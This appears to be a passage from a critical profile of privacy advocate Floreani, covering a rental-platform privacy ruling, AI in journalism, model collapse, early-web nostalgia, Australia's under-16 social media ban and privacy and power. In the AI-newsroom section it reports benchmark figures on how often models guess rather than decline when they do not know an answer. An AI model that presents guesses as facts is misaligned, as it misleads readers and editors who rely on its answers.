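Her answers on bankruptcy and visas are the most open to dispute. A payslip shows that someone can pay now, and a landlord offering a twelve-month lease has some reason to care about a visa that expires in four months. But visas are often renewed and anyone can lose a job, so neither fact is a very good guide. The law firm Mallesons calls the reading of "reasonably necessary" notably strict in *Dark patterns in focus* (2026).

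Kind also found that the company had collected information unfairly. She considered the shortage of rentals, the renter's lack of choice, the risk of breaches and, for the first time in such a case, the design of the form. The company told applicants that more information would "help speed up your application process", and told those who left something out that this might affect whether they seemed suitable. Applicants also had to accept direct marketing to apply, and could unsubscribe only later.

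Kind accepted that the messages might be true. This is the weakest part of the finding, because applicants may want to know that agents prefer complete forms, and deleting the warning will not change that preference. The marketing condition is much harder to defend because it has nothing to do with choosing a tenant.

The company had 60 days to stop collecting ten types of information, including gender, student status, details of past living arrangements and citizenship status. It also had to hire an independent reviewer to examine five other types, including identity and income documents, as well as the design of the form and how long the company keeps data. The reviewer's report was due within six months of the decision, and the company must tell the OAIC by April 2027 how it has responded. Kind did not impose a fine or order compensation. The company had cooperated and, without admitting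 fault, had already agreed to drop several questions.

Floreani told Taylor that the ruling followed a great deal of research, advocacy and reporting, and that platforms routinely collect information with no bearing on whether someone will pay the rent or look after a home. Floreani did some of that advocacy, and Kind refers to it in footnotes to the background of the decision, citing the AHURI report in support of data minimisation and the charity's 2023 Senate submission as evidence of public concern about breaches. The legal reasoning comes mainly from the Act, the OAIC's guidelines and earlier cases, and the investigation began ten months before the AHURI report appeared.

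The decision binds only one company, although Kind expects other platforms to follow it. Lina Przhedetsky, another AHURI author, welcomed the decision but warned in *Landmark privacy determination puts rent tech platforms on notice* (2026) that renters remain vulnerable. An exempt agent can still email applicants a form with every question 2Apply had to remove, unless state law forbids it.

State laws are changing unevenly. Queensland requires agents to offer at least two ways to apply, and South Australia bars them from asking about social media or education. According to Lauer's *AI, privacy, and rental applications* (2026), New South Wales was preparing to limit unnecessary data collection in rental applications.

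The OAIC has meanwhile started to use the enforcement powers it gained in 2024. Crotty (2026) reports in *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* that in January 2026 the OAIC began checking the privacy policies of 60 organisations that collect information in person, including some in the rental and property sector. On 3 December OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices. The policy checks cover what a business tells people about its data practices, so an agency could pass with a clear policy even if its form is intrusive.

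From 10 December 2026, platforms covered by the Act must also state in their privacy policies whether a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could go against someone. CHOICE gives the example of rejecting a rental application. The policies need not include a renter's score.

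## Columns and essays on AI, social media and privacy

Floreani has written at least four columns for Guardian Australia since October 2022, roughly one a year. Two are about renters, one from 2023 is about AI in journalism, and one from 2024 argues against barring under-16s from social media. Their long essays are about as infrequent. Kill Your Darlings published one in September 2022 and another in July 2024, and the two Overland pieces came out in 2022 and 2023. Floreani's Kill Your Darlings biography also mentions the literary journal Meanjin, but gives no title or date for their work there.

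Since starting the PhD, Floreani seems to have written about AI mainly in connection with renting. ADM+S lists its researchers' articles for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, including a piece by Floreani from 21 September 2026. Its title lists "AI bots", personality tests and dodgy reward programs as things that make renting "dehumanising".

### AI in the newsroom

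Floreani's 2023 column began by explaining how the language models behind tools such as ChatGPT work. A model learns to predict which words are likely to come next, and its predictions can be fluent without being true. Publishers were nevertheless using AI to make cheap content, which Floreani saw as an extension of surveillance capitalism. Floreani also warned that models trained on other models' output may get worse.

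Floreani welcomed some uses of AI in newsrooms, including transcription and image descriptions, which help blind readers. A journalist can check a transcript against the recording and a description against the picture, but an article that a model writes from scratch is much harder to check.

The point about prediction is correct but incomplete. Developers start by training a model to predict text, but they then train it further, for instance by rewarding correct answers, so the starting method is a poor guide to how good the finished model will be. Models' abilities have kept rising. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from the previous record of 169.

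Even so, some of the most capable models still often guess when they could decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model does this on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026). The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

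These percentages measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six false answers, slightly fewer than a model that knows only 40 and guesses on 11% of the rest. Floreani's warning still applies to an editor who publishes a model's answers unchecked. But the range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models make things up.

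The evidence on cheap content is more complicated. In June 2023 Michael Miller, the chair of News Corp Australia, told a media congress in Taipei that the company was using AI to produce more than 3,000 hyperlocal articles a week. Some of its editorial staff had not known. Crikey reported that staff wrote to management asking where else the company used AI and seeking a promise of no job cuts. News Corp replied that it had for years used a program to generate fuel prices, traffic, weather, court lists and funeral notices, with journalists overseeing every word. It denied using ChatGPT "or other similar technologies" for these items.

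The company therefore kept the number but distanced itself from how people had interpreted it. If its account is right, the best-known Australian example of AI journalism in 2023 was mostly older automation that filled in routine updates, and it reveals little about language models that invent facts. A later Guardian report, *News Corp bets big on AI tools but journalists voice concerns*, still described the 3,000 articles as the work of generative AI.

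That report also supports Floreani's prediction better than the 2023 figure did. By then, News Corp had introduced a tool called NewsGPT and told reporters to expect training on Story Cutter, which edits and produces copy, reducing the need for subeditors. The journalists' union called the programs a threat to jobs and accountable journalism, while the company said it was exploring ways to improve workplaces, not to replace jobs.

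Advertising is the link with surveillance capitalism. A cheap article attracts visitors, and each visit lets the publisher show an advertisement and record what the reader does. AI has since begun to undermine that business as well. In September 2026 Daniel Angus and Ashwin Nagappa, who work at the same research centre as Floreani, argued that AI search may take traffic and revenue from sites with good material, and that reliable information gets harder to find as sites block the AI companies' crawlers. A reader who gets the answer from a search summary never opens the article, and the search company learns what they wanted to know. Floreani's complaint still largely applies, though a different company collects the data.

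### Model collapse

Floreani took the warning about decay from Jathan Sadowski, now one of their PhD supervisors. Sadowski coined "Habsburg AI" for a model trained so heavily on other models' output that it becomes inbred, like the royal family whose members kept marrying relatives. Researchers call the effect model collapse.

Rare things are lost first. Suppose a word appears on average once in every 10,000 words. A sample of 10,000 words has about a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model trained only on a sample without the word cannot learn it. If that model then generates the training text for the next one, the word is lost permanently. Over many rounds, unusual material disappears, small errors build up, and the output becomes narrower and stranger.

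Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

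The experiment's harshest version throws away the human text after the first round, which nobody building a commercial model would do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They worked out the result exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical method. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error if the data accumulates. This is because the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data after *n* rounds and adds about 1/*n*² to the error, and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... approaches π²/6. Small language models also got worse with replacement and held steady with accumulation.

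Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old human writing mostly stays available, but it is not a complete answer. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even a very small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers also choose and filter their training data, and now deliberately include a lot of generated text.

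Record scores in 2026 show that the general decay Floreani feared has not happened. Developers who train models carelessly still face this danger, but it never meant that all models must get worse. However, benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct and could easily miss a loss of variety in prose, which is closer to Floreani's concern in their next piece on AI.

### Nostalgia for the early web

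*Homesick for Another Internet*, a July 2024 essay for Kill Your Darlings, starts from the fashion for clumsy web pages, pixel art, flip phones and cassettes. Floreani reads this as a longing for a time when the future of technology still seemed open, and they have some sympathy with it. But they doubt that the old internet was as free as people remember. Its privatisation had been under way for nearly a decade by 2000, and the web's openness let companies spread their tracking software so widely. Floreani also quotes the writer Ben Tarnoff, who points out that the early internet's users were fewer and tended to be "whiter and more affluent".

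The essay uses the 1998 film *You've Got Mail* to explain what went wrong. The only character who distrusts computers is an eccentric with an interest in the Luddites, so the audience can laugh him off. A bookshop chain also drives a small independent shop out of business, which illustrates how a few companies came to dominate the web.

Floreani connects this to the late critic Mark Fisher's complaint that culture keeps recycling its past. AI systems find patterns in old data and use them to make predictions, so they may repeat whatever was wrong with the past. Floreani's examples are recruitment tools that disadvantage women, facial recognition that perpetuates racist bias, and automated decisions that keep people in poverty. In culture, Floreani argues, the same process produces dull mixtures of stolen art and writing that is "truly average", both mathematically and in style.

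The argument is strongest for systems that judge people. A program that learns from a company's past hires will tend to favour applicants who resemble them, unless somebody corrects for it. The argument is weaker for generative AI, which can combine patterns in new ways. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI had posted papers that month in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. A system that only averaged existing work could hardly have produced those results.

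Floreani's larger claim is that tools such as ChatGPT "could never" do the work of political imagination, by which they mean picturing a society unlike the present one. New proofs don't settle this, because nobody can check an imagined society the way a mathematician checks a proof. But the essay supports a word as strong as "never" mainly by describing how the models learn. It would have been easier to defend the worry that people will imagine less if they hand the job to a machine, because that doesn't depend on what the machine can do.

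At the end of the essay, Floreani jokes about founding a commune with no internet-connected appliances, but instead of retreating, she proposes a "politics of refusal", in which people organise and decide together when to say no to a technology.

Floreani does not give a view in any known column, essay or interview on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on whether AI could cause human extinction. The 2024 essay mocks the investor Marc Andreessen for suggesting that standing in the way of AI is akin to murder, but that passage is about how technology's promoters treat their critics.

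### The under-16 social media ban

In their 2024 Guardian column, Floreani argued against barring under-16s from social media, saying that age verification would require more data, teenagers would get round it, and nobody had properly listened to young people. Parliament passed the ban that November. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and Facebook have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to about $50 million.

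The first argument for the ban is that the platforms did little before it. Most already had a minimum age of 13, but enforced it by asking for a date of birth, which a child can invent. The eSafety Commissioner reported that children named YouTube most often when asked about harmful content, with almost four in ten reporting exposure there. This persuaded the government to drop YouTube's planned exemption, although Google threatened legal action and YouTube sent the Wiggles, a children's band, to lobby the minister. A common rule also helps parents, because keeping one child off Instagram may cut that child off from friends, but less so if the friends are off it too.

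Floreani accepted part of this case in an interview for *How the internet is about to change for everyone*, an episode of the daily news podcast 7am first released in July 2025. They said that research on social media and young people was conflicting, that harm did occur on YouTube, and that it was reasonable to demand more of the companies, but they questioned whether age verification was the best way to do it.

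On privacy, they warned that everyone, including adults, would have to prove their age and would give more information to companies that already had too much. Anika Wells, the communications minister, addressed some of this by pointing out that platforms must offer an alternative to identity documents and can often work out a user's age from what they already know. Someone who has had a Facebook account since 2009, for example, is clearly over 16. Many adults may therefore never face a check, so Floreani's claim that everyone would have to prove their age was too broad.

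But this way of sparing adults depends on the profiling that privacy advocates want to end. A company that has kept years of records can let its users through without further checks, while one that has practised data minimisation may have to ask for a face scan or credit card details. Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay (2026), warns in *The UK’s social media ban* that platforms may collect even more data to show that they took reasonable steps. When Australia's ban began, Finlay (2025) objected in *Keeping kids safe shouldn’t mean a loss of privacy for everyone* to making people trade privacy for participation.

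Floreani cited Britain's new age checks for pornography to support the prediction about evasion. One VPN company, whose software disguises a user's location, reported that daily British sign-ups rose by more than 18,000% within days. This is weak evidence about children, because the figure comes from a single company, comes without a starting number, and probably includes many adults who did not want to identify themselves to a pornography site. Her other British example is less well known and perhaps more useful: some small, harmless forums blocked British visitors altogether because they could not afford age checks or the risk of a fine.

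Finlay cites later Australian evidence from a compliance update by the eSafety Commissioner. Among parents whose children had social media accounts before the ban, 70% said their children still had active accounts. The true share could be higher, because parents don't know about every account. In the week before the ban, the newsletter The Weekly Cybers noted a report of a 15-year-old Snapchat user who found it easy to avoid.

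This mostly bears out Floreani's prediction, but the 70% figure does not separate teenagers who got past a check from those whose platform never checked them. Stricter enforcement could still work for the second group, and by September 2026 the government was preparing to strengthen the law. The figure also does not show whether the children who left are safer or happier, which is the purpose of the ban.

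The complaint that young people were not heard is about process. A good process might have led to the same law, but it could have given more weight to what some of them stood to lose. Finlay points out that children have rights to information and expression as well as to protection, and that marginalised young people often find friendship and understanding online. Two teenagers took their objections to the High Court, which agreed to hear their challenge, but not before the ban took effect.

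Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, raised a different danger in *Laws not bans can make kids safer online*. She argued that once children were officially absent, platforms would no longer need to be safe for them, which would leave those who got round the ban worse off. That risk is serious if the 70% figure is roughly right. The government's answer is a digital duty of care, a separate law it was drafting in 2026 to make platforms responsible for the safety of their services. Floreani's demand that platforms be safer for people of all ages fits that law much better than it fits a ban.

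### Who privacy protects

Floreani's objection to age checks treats privacy as a protection for ordinary people, but in an earlier essay, *The New Privacy Paradox* (Kill Your Darlings, September 2022), they argue that privacy depends on power. They write that poor and marginalised people have to give it up to get what they need, while powerful people expect to keep theirs and design the systems that protect it.

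Most of the examples are Australian. Under the Workforce Australia program, welfare recipients had to disclose illnesses, disabilities and caring duties or risk losing their payments. Floreani asks what consent can mean when refusing leaves someone unable to afford food. Renters hand over their life stories but often never learn their landlord's name. The government watches asylum seekers closely but keeps their living conditions secret. It was ordered to pay compensation for exposing the personal details of almost 10,000 of them, six years after the breach.

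Privacy can also shield people who do harm. Floreani notes that the privacy of the home has long hidden domestic abuse, even though a victim may depend on privacy to stay safe from an abuser. Similarly, deleted messages and short retention periods protect people from surveillance but can destroy evidence that someone needs to support a complaint. Floreani says much less about this drawback of data minimisation in her campaign writing.

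The essay then discusses Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask companies to erase their personal information and search engines to remove links. The idea grew out of a French principle that an old criminal conviction should not follow someone for life. Critics feared the right would erase history or hide dangerous people. Floreani thinks those fears were overblown, because European law requires the right to be balanced against freedom of information and the public interest, but she accepts that some actions should not be forgotten.

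They don't offer a test for deciding which. They blame unequal power over information, and say the long-term remedy includes forms of justice that don't rely on prison. This explains why the same rule can help one person and hurt another, but it gives little help to an official who has to decide this year how long to keep a complaint file. A narrower rule could solve part of the problem, such as a duty to preserve records once someone has complained and to delete the rest on schedule. It would not help a person who comes forward after the records are gone.
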